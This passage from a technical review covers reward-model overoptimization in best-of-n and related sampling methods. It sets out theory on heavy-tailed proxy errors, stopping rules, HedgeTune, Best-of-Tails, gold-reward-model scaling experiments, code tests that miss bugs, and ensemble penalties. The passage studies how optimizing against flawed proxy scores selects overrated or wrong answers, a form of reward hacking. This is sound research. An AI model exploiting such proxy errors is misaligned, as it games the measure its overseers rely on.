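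Best-of-n can't follow this recipe, because the recipe makes some answers ten million times as likely at t = 1,000. A second theorem in the paper applies more directly. It describes how the average true reward of answers scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises, which is much like raising n. The theorem assumes that the error is independent of the true reward, slightly more regular than heavy tails alone require, and sufficiently heavier-tailed than the true reward. Under these conditions, the average true reward falls back to the base policy's average, because a very high score almost always comes from an extreme error on an answer of ordinary quality.

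In a simple best-of-n example, true reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model is exact for 999 answers in 1,000. Each remaining answer gets an enormous positive error. These errors vary so much in size that true reward has no influence on which overrated answer is selected.

| n | Chance of drawing an overrated answer | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 |
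| 16 | 1.6% | 1.74 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% | about 0 |

Independent errors can therefore cause overoptimization if their tail is heavy enough. But Kwa and colleagues prove that when independent errors are sufficiently light-tailed, as normally distributed errors are, average true reward keeps rising with the threshold, and rises without limit if true reward is unbounded.

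### Whether real reward models fit these conditions

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normally distributed. Its scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were harder to classify, but random tokens are not a realistic base policy.

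Since sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also used an adversarial search to build high-scoring token sequences directly. Even the best sequence would be of little use to a policy with a KL limit, because returning it 1% of the time would use about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. Best-of-n would need about 1.7 million samples to reach the same divergence, and would raise the score far more. These tests make heavy-tailed scores look unlikely in the two models, but 16,000 samples are too few to learn much about errors that occur once in a million answers. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

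In training, a developer can prevent catastrophic Goodhart by squashing the reward scores into a fixed range. This doesn't change which sample best-of-n picks if the ranking stays the same. The results of best-of-n depend mainly on how the reward model's errors relate to quality.

Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice, and they give an example of how dependence can do harm. True reward is again standard normal. Answers with a true reward between −1 and 1 get a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others get exact scores. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet almost all of the very highest scores go to answers in that middle range, so with unlimited search the expected true reward can't exceed 1. They suspect that similar dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall, even though reward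 models appear to have light tails.

### The contest between correct and incorrect answers

For questions with right and wrong answers, the reward model's scores depend on correctness in a simple way, with one distribution for correct answers and another for incorrect ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) build their analysis on this in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. Best-of-n succeeds only if the top-scoring correct answer scores higher than the top-scoring incorrect one. If a single draw is correct with probability p, the first is the highest of about np scores and the second is the highest of about n(1−p).

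Suppose both groups have normal scores, with means μc and μw and standard deviations σc and σw for correct and incorrect answers. At n = 2, selection helps if a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time, which means μc > μw. At very large n, the group with the wider spread wins, because its maximum grows faster. Ignoring ties, this gives four patterns:

| Higher mean | Wider spread | Accuracy as n grows |
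|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Rises steadily |
| Correct | Incorrect | Rises, then falls towards zero |
| Incorrect | Correct | Falls, then rises |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | Falls steadily |

If the spreads are equal, the group with the higher mean also wins at large n. The paper uses extreme value theory, which describes how maxima behave, to extend the large-n analysis to other distributions. A heavy tail in the combined scores isn't necessarily harmful, because the answers in it may be correct.

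Even in the favourable patterns, sampling is much less efficient with a reward model than with a perfect checker. A perfect checker fails only if all n answers are wrong, and the chance of that falls exponentially with n. With a reward model whose scores are normally distributed, the failure rate of best-of-n falls roughly as a power of n. If correct and incorrect answers have the same mean score and the correct answers' scores have 1.2 times the spread, ten times as many samples remove only about two-thirds of the failures.

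### The crossover formula

Yano and colleagues estimate where incorrect answers catch up in the second pattern. The maximum of n normal scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n). Setting the two maxima equal gives

n* = exp[(μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)]

The formula is extremely sensitive to the difference in spreads. With a mean gap of 1, n* is about 270,000 when the spreads differ by 0.2, about 259 when they differ by 0.3, and about 23 when they differ by 0.4. A developer who measures the difference as 0.3, give or take 0.05, knows only that n* is between about 60 and 3,000.

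The crossover also differs from the n with the highest accuracy. Suppose half the base policy's answers are correct, correct scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and incorrect scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.3. Then n* is 259, but a numerical calculation puts the peak at about n = 15, where accuracy is 71%. Accuracy falls to about 64% by n = 259 and returns to its starting level of 50% only near n = 3,000. The approximation for the maximum is poor at these values of n, and the formula ignores p. Yano and colleagues report that n* agreed well with the peaks in their simulations, but they describe it as a rough scale, not an exact optimum.

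### Scores on real problems

To test the theory, Yano and colleagues used an existing collection of 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem–model pairs. The problems come from GSM8K, MATH, the formal proof set MiniF2F and the programming set CodeContests. Six reward models scored the answers: four Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, and RAMO, which also has 8 billion parameters.

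The paper reports average scores for six reward models on three combinations of problem set and base policy. Correct answers had the higher mean in all 18 cases, and incorrect answers had the larger variance in 16. About 71% of individual problems had both features, and so should eventually show overoptimization if scores are normally distributed.

Overall accuracy nevertheless kept rising up to n = 8,192 with all four reward models for which the paper gives full figures. With the smallest Skywork model, it rose from 32.6% at n = 32 to 37.3% at n = 8,192. One explanation is that the crossover often lies beyond 8,192. Another is that variance measures both tails, and only the upper one affects best-of-n. On GSM8K, incorrect answers had left-skewed scores with every reward model, so much of their extra spread came from very low scores, which are harmless. The scores were also often far from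 normally distributed. When RAMO scored Pythia-12B's answers to MATH problems, a standard test found the scores consistent with a normal distribution on 47% of problems for correct answers but only 5% for incorrect ones. Best-of-n does fail when the highest-scoring incorrect answers outscore the highest-scoring correct ones, but means and variances don't reliably predict which will score higher.

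### Stopping without labels

A user normally doesn't know which answers are correct, so Yano and colleagues estimate the two groups from the scores alone. Their stopping rule works like this:

1. Draw at least 32 answers and score them.
2. Fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores.
3. Treat the component with the higher mean as the correct answers.
4. If the other component has the wider spread, calculate n* from the fit.
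5. Stop once the number of answers drawn reaches n*, and return the top scorer. Otherwise draw more, up to the planned budget.

The table gives accuracy on the problems where overoptimization occurred, then overall accuracy at the full budget of 8,192.

| Reward model | Affected problems, n = 32 | Affected, n = 8,192 | Affected, with stopping | All problems, without → with stopping | Samples saved |
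|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.7B | 15.8% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 37.3% → 37.3% | 28% |
| Skywork 4B | 25.2% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 37.5% → 37.6% | 21% |
| Skywork 8B (Qwen version) | 15.7% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 39.5% → 39.4% | 28% |
| Allen Institute 8B | 19.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 34.3% → 35.0% | 32% |

The rule slows the decline on affected problems but falls far short of preventing it. Stopping at 32 samples would have been much better on those problems, but it would have lowered overall accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points. The rule's clearest benefit is that it saves a fifth to a third of the samples with almost no loss of overall accuracy. It also did better than five variants of an earlier stopping method at larger budgets. At an average of 1,024 samples, its accuracy was 33.9%, while theirs was at most 32.2%.

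Step 3 is the weak point. Incorrect answers had the higher mean on 11% of problems. They usually also had the wider spread, so the rule never stopped early and the user got ordinary best-of-n. On 1.4% of problems, the correct answers had the lower mean and the wider spread, so stopping early could prevent a later recovery. Yano and colleagues suggest stopping only if the means differ by at least 1.0, which would cut the share of problems at risk to 0.4%.

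The method can also fail in ways that are harder to count. The two fitted components might separate long answers from short ones or, when every answer is wrong, one common mistake from another. Because n* is so sensitive to the spreads, checking it after every new answer also makes it more likely that a noisy estimate will stop the search too soon. The paper limits the method to verifiable problems and says it may not work if scores don't form two roughly normal groups.

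### How often true reward can change direction

A developer who has labels for true reward can estimate the turning point directly. Khalaf and colleagues offer a theorem meant to make this easy. They argue that as n grows, the expected true reward rises throughout, falls throughout, rises to a single peak and then falls, or falls to a single trough and then rises. These are the same four patterns as in the contest between correct and incorrect answers. The theorem is titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it permits steady improvement. This happens in the example with independent normal errors, so overoptimization is not inevitable in every case.

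The theorem is also too broad as stated. If every overrated answer in the example with one overrated answer in 1,000 gets the same bonus of 10 points, expected true reward peaks at about 2.3 near n = 150 and falls to about 0.9 near n = 2,500. It then rises again, reaching about 2.5 at n = 100,000, because a search that draws many overrated answers returns the best of them. The theorem requires a bounded true reward, but cutting off the far tails of the normal distribution would change almost nothing. The proof applies a result about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with n.

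A narrower version does hold. Let r(u) be the average true reward of answers at proxy quantile u. For smooth r, the rate at which expected true reward changes with n is

∫ r′(u) × (−log u) × u^n du

This is a weighted sum of the slopes of r, and the weights shift towards the top quantiles as n grows. If r rises up to some quantile and falls beyond it, the sum can change sign only once, from positive to negative. The best-of-n curve therefore turns at most once if average true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. In the counterexample, average true reward changes direction twice, dropping sharply where the overrated answers begin and then rising again among them.

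### Finding the turning point with HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues turn the theorem into an algorithm called HedgeTune. It takes a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true rewards, replaces each proxy score by its quantile, and solves

∫ r(u) × (1 + n·log u) × u^(n−1) du = 0

At the optimal n, a slight increase in n does not change the expected true reward. In one of their examples, the true reward r(u) at quantile u of the proxy score is proportional to u^12 × (1 − u), so it peaks at the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the top. The expected true reward is then proportional to n/((n+12)(n+13)), which is highest at n = 12 and n = 13, where it takes the same value.

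The equation holds at troughs as well as peaks, and it may have several solutions if r changes direction more than once. A developer who has the labels can avoid both problems by calculating the expected true reward for every n and plotting the curve.

A shortage of labels for the highest-scoring answers is harder to fix. With 1,000 labelled answers to a prompt, an estimate of the true reward at n = 1,000 puts 63% of its weight on the highest-scoring one. Labels from many prompts can be combined, but this gives one n for all of them, even if their turning points differ. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a stronger reward model or a language model as the judge, which makes labels easier to get but adds the judge's own errors.

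HedgeTune can also tune the temperature in soft best-of-n. For a fixed n, it looks for the temperature at which proxy quantile and true reward are no longer correlated, on average, among the selected answers. Tuning the temperature is less reliable because the single-extremum theorem doesn't cover soft best-of-n, and simple estimates were numerically unstable even in the toy example.

### Best-of-Poisson

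Khalaf and colleagues also propose a sampler called Best-of-Poisson. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, samples that many answers plus one, and returns the top scorer. Averaging over the random number gives a chance of u·e^(−μ(1−u)) that all the answers fall at or below quantile u. The density ratio at u is therefore

(1 + μu) × e^(−μ(1−u))

Best-of-Poisson is very close to the exponential weighting that gives the highest average proxy *quantile* for a given KL divergence. Its extra divergence is at most 0.007 nats, and it doesn't need a separate temperature.

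The practical benefit of Best-of-Poisson looks small, because best-of-16 is already within about 0.002 nats of the optimum by this measure. The result also assumes that proxy rewards are uniformly distributed. Converting scores to quantiles satisfies that assumption but changes the goal from the highest average score to the highest average rank. Its remaining advantage is finer control, because μ can take any positive value while n must be a whole number. Best-of-Poisson offers no special protection from a bad reward model, and in the experiments its true reward rose and fell much as best-of-n's did.

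### Experiments with known true rewards

In their first experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and treated a reward model's scores as the true rewards. They then built proxy rewards that agreed with the true rewards except at the top, where the order was reversed. True reward rose and then fell as n grew, and HedgeTune located the peak. Even when only the top 5% of answers had reversed scores, soft best-of-n at a well-chosen temperature beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% from n = 50 onwards. The experiment confirms that HedgeTune works when overoptimization has exactly the expected form.

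In the second experiment, the team trained small reward models on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger reward model, which served as the gold reward model. They deliberately corrupted either none or 25% of the labels and used four random seeds for each setting. They then used the small models to score 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. With some small models, the gold reward peaked and then declined, and a suitable n or temperature avoided the decline. Others disagreed with the gold reward model so badly that the best policy was no selection. The team found good settings with an ordinary hyperparameter search, so the experiment shows that safe settings exist but is weaker evidence for HedgeTune itself.

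### Best-of-Tails

Hsu and colleagues adjust the selection rule separately for each prompt, again without labels. Their method, Best-of-Tails, rescales proxy scores to run from 0 to 1 and picks each candidate with probability proportional to

[1 + (α − 1)·r/λ]^(1/(α−1))

Here r is the candidate's score, λ is a temperature and α is a caution setting between 1 and 2. As α approaches 1, the weight approaches e^(r/λ), the exponential used in soft best-of-n. At α = 2, the weight is 1 + r/λ. With λ = 0.1, a candidate scoring 1.0 is 148 times as likely to be selected as one scoring 0.5 when α is close to 1, 2.9 times as likely at α = 1.5, and 1.8 times as likely at α = 2.

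The method sets α from the top scores. It assumes that the chance of a score within u of the maximum is about u^(1/κ), and estimates κ with the Hill estimator. This estimator takes the top √n scores and the next score below them, divides that next score's distance from the maximum by each top score's distance, and averages the logarithms of the ratios. The method then sets α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is the median estimate of κ across prompts, so a prompt with the median estimate gets α = 1.5.

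Hsu and colleagues call a large κ a heavy tail, meaning that high scores are common. At κ = 10, about 79% of answers score within 0.1 of the maximum, compared with one in ten billion at κ = 0.1. Kwa and colleagues use the term differently in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, to mean that rare scores are enormous.

The argument for the method compares upper bounds on the loss of true reward. Exponential weights give the smaller bound when high scores are rare, because finding them takes strong selection. When high scores are common, strong selection gains less, and linear weights give the smaller bound because they change the distribution less. A smaller upper bound doesn't prove better performance, and Hsu and colleagues describe their formula for α as a heuristic.

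The tests of Best-of-Tails covered GSM8K, MATH and the mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU, with three base policies, four reward models and n up to 1,024. A further test used open-ended instructions, with a gold reward model supplying the true reward. Best-of-n tended to overoptimize at large n, and linear weighting stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached higher true rewards than linear weighting and avoided the later decline of best-of-n.

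The linear rule is a weak baseline, at least in the form the paper gives. It lacks the cut-off in the chi-squared sampler of Huang and colleagues, so it never makes an answer scoring 1.0 more than twice as likely as one scoring 0.5, however small λ is. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n would be a harder test.

### What the scores can't reveal

Best-of-Tails can choose the wrong amount of search because it doesn't account for whether the highest-scoring answers are correct. Suppose two prompts produce the same distribution of proxy scores, but the top 1% of answers are all correct on the first prompt and all wrong on the second. Best-of-Tails estimates the same κ for both and applies the same caution, although the right choice is a large search on the first and a small one on the second. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that score distributions with several peaks can distort their tail estimate,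 and a mixture of correct and incorrect answers can easily produce such distributions.

The stopping rule of Yano and colleagues would also treat these two prompts alike. It infers correctness by assuming that the higher-scoring group is the correct one, which held on 89% of their problems. No method that uses only the scores can do better than such an assumption, because swapping the labels "correct" and "incorrect" leaves every score unchanged. A developer who wants evidence about a particular reward model therefore needs some trusted labels. Labels on high-scoring answers are the most informative about a large search (a later section covers choosing n from audits of selected outputs).

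## Measurements of where true quality peaks

Measuring where true quality peaks requires trusted labels on many prompts, and developers have to repeat the measurement for each new reward model. Human ratings on that scale are expensive, so most researchers use a larger reward model as the judge or choose questions whose answers a program can check.

### Gold reward models

In the first design, the larger model is the gold reward model, and its scores count as the true reward. The experiment runs like this:

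1. Sample pairs of answers from the base policy and label the one with the higher gold score as preferred.
2. Train smaller reward models on these comparisons.
3. Sample a large pool of answers to each test prompt and score them all with both the gold model and the smaller ones.
4. For each n, calculate the average gold score of the answer that a smaller model would select.

One pool of N answers is enough to estimate true quality at every n. If the answers are ranked by proxy reward, the one in position j from the bottom is the highest-ranked in a random draw of n with probability C(j−1, n−1)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. As with HedgeTune, the estimate is less reliable when n is close to N.

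Because labels cost almost nothing, researchers can vary the number of comparisons or the size of the reward model, hold everything else fixed and measure how the turning point shifts. They also know the "true" reward of every answer, which would be too expensive to collect from human raters.

The experiment can detect only disagreements between the smaller reward model and the gold model. If both overrate long answers, selecting long answers raises both scores and looks like progress. Training makes shared mistakes more likely, because the smaller model learns the gold model's mistakes as if they were correct. The experiment also can't detect mistakes that the gold model learned from people, such as preferring answers that merely look right. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their study.

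Language models used as judges often make the same errors. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that, of 11,015 wrong answers to problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics questions, a third were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. A turning point measured with a gold reward model is therefore more likely to be too late than too early, although a gold model that misjudges unusual answers could also exaggerate a decline.

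### The curve of Gao and colleagues

Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters and trained other reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion. The base policy had 1.2 billion parameters. They generated 100,000 comparisons, held out 10,000 for validation, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

Averaged over prompts, the gold score R rose and then fell as n grew. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the results fitted

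R = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants for each reward model. They chose this formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to n = 60,000.

Normally distributed rewards would produce the linear part. In the earlier example with independent normal errors, the expected true reward is between 0.92 and 0.94 times d at n = 16, 100 and 1,000, so α is about 0.93 and β is close to zero. The β term measures the additional harm, which Gao and colleagues attribute mostly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

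To find the peak, set the slope of the curve to zero:

α − 2βd = 0, so d = α/(2β)

The gold score there is α²/(4β). (A plot caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is its position.)

With α = 1 and β = 0.25, round numbers chosen for illustration, the gold score peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which best-of-n reaches at about n = 147. The gold score is 1.00 there, compared with 0.90 at n = 16, 0.95 at n = 1,000 and 0.66 at n = 60,000. If α/β were 10% larger, the peak would move to about n = 340.

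On a curve like this, any n from about 34 to 860 gives at least 96% of the maximum gain, so the best n is hard to measure but not very important. A developer who is unsure should choose a low n in that range, which takes less compute.

The curve is an average, and single prompts can behave quite differently. The paper lists the answers that a small reward model selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 it selected "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it selected an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34, and at n = 30,000 a definition of a pothole, which scored 0.55. Because the pothole definition scored higher than the correct answer, the change from n = 10 to n = 30,000 counts as an improvement in the experiment.

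### How size and data moved the peak

Larger reward models led to higher gold scores and allowed more search before those scores fell. Both constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count, and β fell as the model grew.

The amount of training data had a less regular effect. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that threshold, more data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but α and β did not follow a simple formula. Gao and colleagues warn that the threshold may be peculiar to their set-up, because it contradicted some of their unpublished results.

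Training repeatedly on the same data helped much less than collecting more. On held-out comparisons, guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686, four passes through the same 2,000 gave 0.684, and one pass through 8,000 gave 0.655. Weak evidence also suggests that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust to search, whether they reached that loss through size or data. If so, validation loss would be an easy way to compare reward models, though it wouldn't show where true quality peaks.

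Increasing the base policy from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters barely changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked. The larger policy started from a better score and gained less from selection. This comparison covers only two sizes.

Reinforcement learning, which trains the language model itself to earn high scores, used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy reward, and its gold score peaked at a much higher KL divergence. A developer who has found a safe KL limit for training therefore can't convert it into a safe n.

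### A limit set by the number of comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply a formula for the effect of data. In their model, every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. The developer has M pairwise comparisons, chosen without knowing the rewards or the prompt. For any policy whose KL divergence from the base policy is at most K, the average gain in true reward satisfies

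gain ≤ σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof derives two limits separately, and the smaller one applies.

The first bound comes from the KL divergence. The base policy picks answers without regard to reward, so the reward of its answer is a normal draw. By a standard inequality, a policy at divergence K can then raise the average reward by at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every t > 0. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

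The second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and on average at most 2pM of them suit the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other answer, so choosing an answer outside them gains nothing on average. Even with the exact reward of every compared answer, a policy could only pick the best of roughly 2pM normal draws, for an expected gain of at most σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)).

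If 1% of answers suit any given prompt, the data limit is 2.9σ with 3,000 comparisons and 4.2σ with 300,000. A hundred times as much data raises the limit by less than half.

The amount of search that the data can support grows much faster. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), where pM is the number of relevant comparisons, more search no longer raises the bound. For best-of-n, K is about log n − 1, so the bound stops rising when n reaches about 2.7 × (1 + 2pM). The useful n therefore grows roughly in proportion to pM.

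That proportion is the optimistic end of what the paper proves. To show that the bound is nearly attainable, Aouad and colleagues use all M comparisons to rank about √(2M) answers, comparing every pair. Only about p√(2M) of these suit the prompt, so useful n grows with the square root of M. When the numbers are large, the two results differ by a factor of at most about √2 in reward, but by much more in n. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, search stops helping in the construction at about n = 20, while the upper bound allows for benefits up to about n = 16,000. Nobody knows p for real prompts, and the paper treats it as a stylized measure of how well comparisons generalize from one prompt to another.

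The theory also predicts a plateau, not a decline. Its policies may use any amount up to K nats, whereas best-of-n always uses the full amount. The reward model in the proof also gives each answer its average true reward given the comparisons, so an answer that nobody compared gets an average score. A real reward model extrapolates to such answers and sometimes rates them far too highly. Aouad and colleagues advise against letting K grow faster than log(pM) because of the risk of overoptimization, but their theorem doesn't show that risk. The evidence for it comes from experiments like Gao and colleagues'.

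### The experiment with 300,000 comparisons

Their own experiment repeats the gold-reward design with newer models. The gold model is a Llama-based reward model with 70 billion parameters, and the smaller reward models are Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The gold model and the smaller models come from different families, which may reduce shared errors, whereas all of Gao and colleagues' models had the GPT-3 architecture.

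The team formed 300 pairs of answers for each of 1,000 training prompts. They increased the number of pairs, M, from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, so the smallest data set covers only two prompts. They then sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each reward model, they found the n with the highest average gold score and recorded that score. The table shows how well different formulas fitted the peak scores of ten reward models with 0.6 billion parameters (an R² of 1 would be a perfect fit).

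| Peak gold score grows with | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. For the smallest reward model, they don't distinguish √(log M) from log M, because log M only doubles over this range, from 6.4 to 12.6, and a square root is almost a straight line over such a short interval. When the team added realistic noise, which flipped a third of the labels, log M fitted the smallest model slightly better. For the reward models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and noise-free labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better.

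Both formulas imply that reward grows slowly with more data. Under the √(log M) fit, doubling the data from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons would add only about 9% as much reward as increasing it from 600 to 300,000 did.

These fits describe the height of the peak, not its position, so they don't test whether useful n grows in proportion to M. The design also can't separate the benefit of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts, because the two increase together. On all four prompts the paper examines, the gold scores weren't normally distributed but had a longer tail on the low side. The formula therefore works even when its assumptions don't hold, which is encouraging, but why it works remains unclear.

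### Mathematics problems with known answers

Using questions with checkable answers avoids the gold model's errors. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) made the earliest well-known measurement of this kind in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, which introduced GSM8K. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a 6-billion-parameter verifier to predict the label. Such a verifier is a reward model trained on correctness instead of preferences.

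Cobbe and colleagues found that the share of test problems solved rose until about n = 400 and then began to fall. They suggested that the larger searches were finding solutions that the verifier wrongly scored highly. They used n = 100 in most of their work because it gave most of the benefit. They also let the top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer, which worked best with the top three to five of 100 samples and about the top 30 of 3,200. Voting makes a large search safer because one overrated solution can no longer decide the result.

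Newer measurements include much steeper declines. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, took answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and selected among them with OASST, the weakest reward model in Huang and colleagues' experiments:

| Problem set | Best accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

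On BigBench-Hard, a developer who had settled on n = 512 would have lost nine-tenths of the achievable accuracy, so the flat peak in Gao and colleagues' curve isn't something to rely on. (The MATH-500 figures look low for this language model, and strict rules for reading off the final answer may explain part of that.)

Best-of-n can also fall behind other methods. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) compares it with majority voting, which returns the most common final answer, on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. For language models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, best-of-n with a trained verifier was slightly worse than voting at small n and far worse at large n. The extra samples would therefore have been more useful for voting, though best-of-n's own accuracy did not necessarily fall as n grew.

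### Programs that pass imperfect tests

For code, a common method is to keep generating programs until one passes a set of tests. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied what happens when the tests miss bugs. They selected programs using the original tests from the programming benchmark HumanEval, then used a much more thorough set, HumanEval+, to check whether those programs were correct.

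Suppose each attempt at a task passes with probability s, and a fraction q of passing programs are correct. The chance of ending up with a correct program within n attempts is

q × (1 − (1 − s)^n)

Accuracy rises towards q but never exceeds it, because more attempts don't make a passing program more likely to be correct. Stroebl and colleagues found that q was lower for weaker language models. For some, q was below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so no amount of resampling could match it.

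Under this formula, accuracy never falls. A turning point appears once a buggy program counts as worse than no program and the tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 50% chance of passing per attempt and no false passes. The other half are hard, with a 1% chance of passing per attempt, and only a fifth of the passing programs are correct. A correct program earns 1 point, a buggy one loses 1 point, and submitting nothing scores 0. The average score peaks at 0.48 with n = 7 and drops to 0.31 by n = 100. By the seventh attempt nearly all the easy tasks are solved, so later passes come almost entirely from hard tasks, where most passing programs are wrong.

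Stroebl and colleagues observed the same mechanism in their data. When the penalty for a bug was four times the benefit of a correct program, the best n was 5 or less for all four models compared. At high enough penalties, the best choice was not to attempt the task. The false-pass rate rose steeply with n for Llama-3.1-70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, so their best n was much higher at low penalties. The researchers do not explain why the false-pass rates rose differently.

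These small values of n don't carry over directly to best-of-n, because resampling can end without an answer when nothing passes, while best-of-n always returns one, however poor the candidates are.

Iyengar confirmed and extended the results with 17 language models. His "false-positive rate", the chance that a wrong program passes, rose with model strength, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the findings of Stroebl and colleagues, who measured the chance that a passing program is wrong. That chance can be lower for stronger models because they write fewer wrong programs, even though a larger share of those pass. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass. Then about 3% of its passing programs are wrong. For a weak model that is right 10% of the time, with 1.5% of its wrong programs passing, the figure is about 12%.

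### Why no single n transfers

True quality peaks at values of n ranging from 1 to beyond the largest tested. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) has the widest comparison, covering 13 reward models on five kinds of checkable task with n up to 32. It also examines mathematics problems more closely, with n up to 256.

| Reward model | Task | Largest n tested | n with the best accuracy |
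|---|---|---|---|
| Starling 7B | Code (MBPP+) | 32 | 1 |
| Eurus 7B | Code (MBPP+) | 32 | 2 |
| Tulu 3 8B, sees only the answer | MATH-500 | 256 | 4 |
| Tulu 3 8B, sees question and answer | MATH-500 | 256 | 64 |
| Skywork 4B, sees question and answer | MATH-500 | 256 | 256 |

Selection clearly failed in only six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, where the top eighth of answers by score was less accurate than the average answer. All six were on MBPP+, a set of short programming tasks. The same reward models passed this check on the other four tasks, so an n that is safe for mathematics may not be safe for code. Even Nemotron, which has 340 billion parameters, was among the reward models for which any selection on MBPP+ lowered accuracy. The accuracy of the answers it selected fell by 7.6 percentage points between n = 1 and n = 32.

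The two Tulu rows use the same reward model and the same answers. Leaving out the question moved the peak from n = 64 to n = 4, and accuracy fell 6 points from that peak by n = 256. With the question included, the decline after n = 64 was too small to distinguish from noise. The missing information doesn't seem to be the whole reason, because the peak was at n = 96 when Gui and colleagues kept the usual conversation format but masked the question's text. The format itself may have mattered, so a seemingly harmless change to the software around a reward model could invalidate an earlier choice of n.

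Changing the base policy can have a similar effect. Iyengar compared 19 reward models on wrong answers from Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. With 16 of the 19, the larger model's wrong answers were more likely to pass a fixed score threshold. Adjusting the threshold for each language model removed the difference, but best-of-n has no threshold to adjust. Gao and colleagues found that the peak hardly moved with the size of the base policy, which is reassuring, but they tested only one family of models, and their gold reward model may miss the same errors as those models.

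A curve that is still rising at the largest n tested is also weak evidence about larger searches, because rare overrated answers, like the one in 1,000 in the earlier example, hardly affect a small search. Gui and colleagues prove that no pool of answers can rule out a decline when n is larger than the pool.

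## Experiments that penalize uncertain rewards

A reward model gives each answer a score but no standard error, so developers who want to penalize uncertain scores must estimate the uncertainty separately. They usually train several reward models and measure how much their scores for the same answer differ, as engineers do with ensembles of surrogate models.

### Three ways to combine scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three rules. One averages the scores from all the reward models, and another takes the lowest. The third is

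average score − λ × variance of the scores

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. None of them needs the prior that the optimizer's-curse correction requires. The scores below are invented, with λ = 0.5:

| Answer | Scores from five reward models | Average | Minimum | Average − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: good | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| B: one model overrates it | 5.0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
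| C: every model overrates it | 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

Between A and B, the average picks B because of one mistaken score, while the other two rules pick A. If C is also a candidate, all three rules pick it.

The scale of the scores matters more here than in ordinary best-of-n. Doubling every score doubles the average but quadruples the variance, so a λ that works for one ensemble may be wrong for another. Each reward model's scores for a prompt also include an arbitrary constant, which doesn't affect the ranking by average but can affect the ranking by minimum. If one model's scores are ten points lower than the others', the minimum always comes from that model, and the other four have no influence. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards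 a sum of zero.

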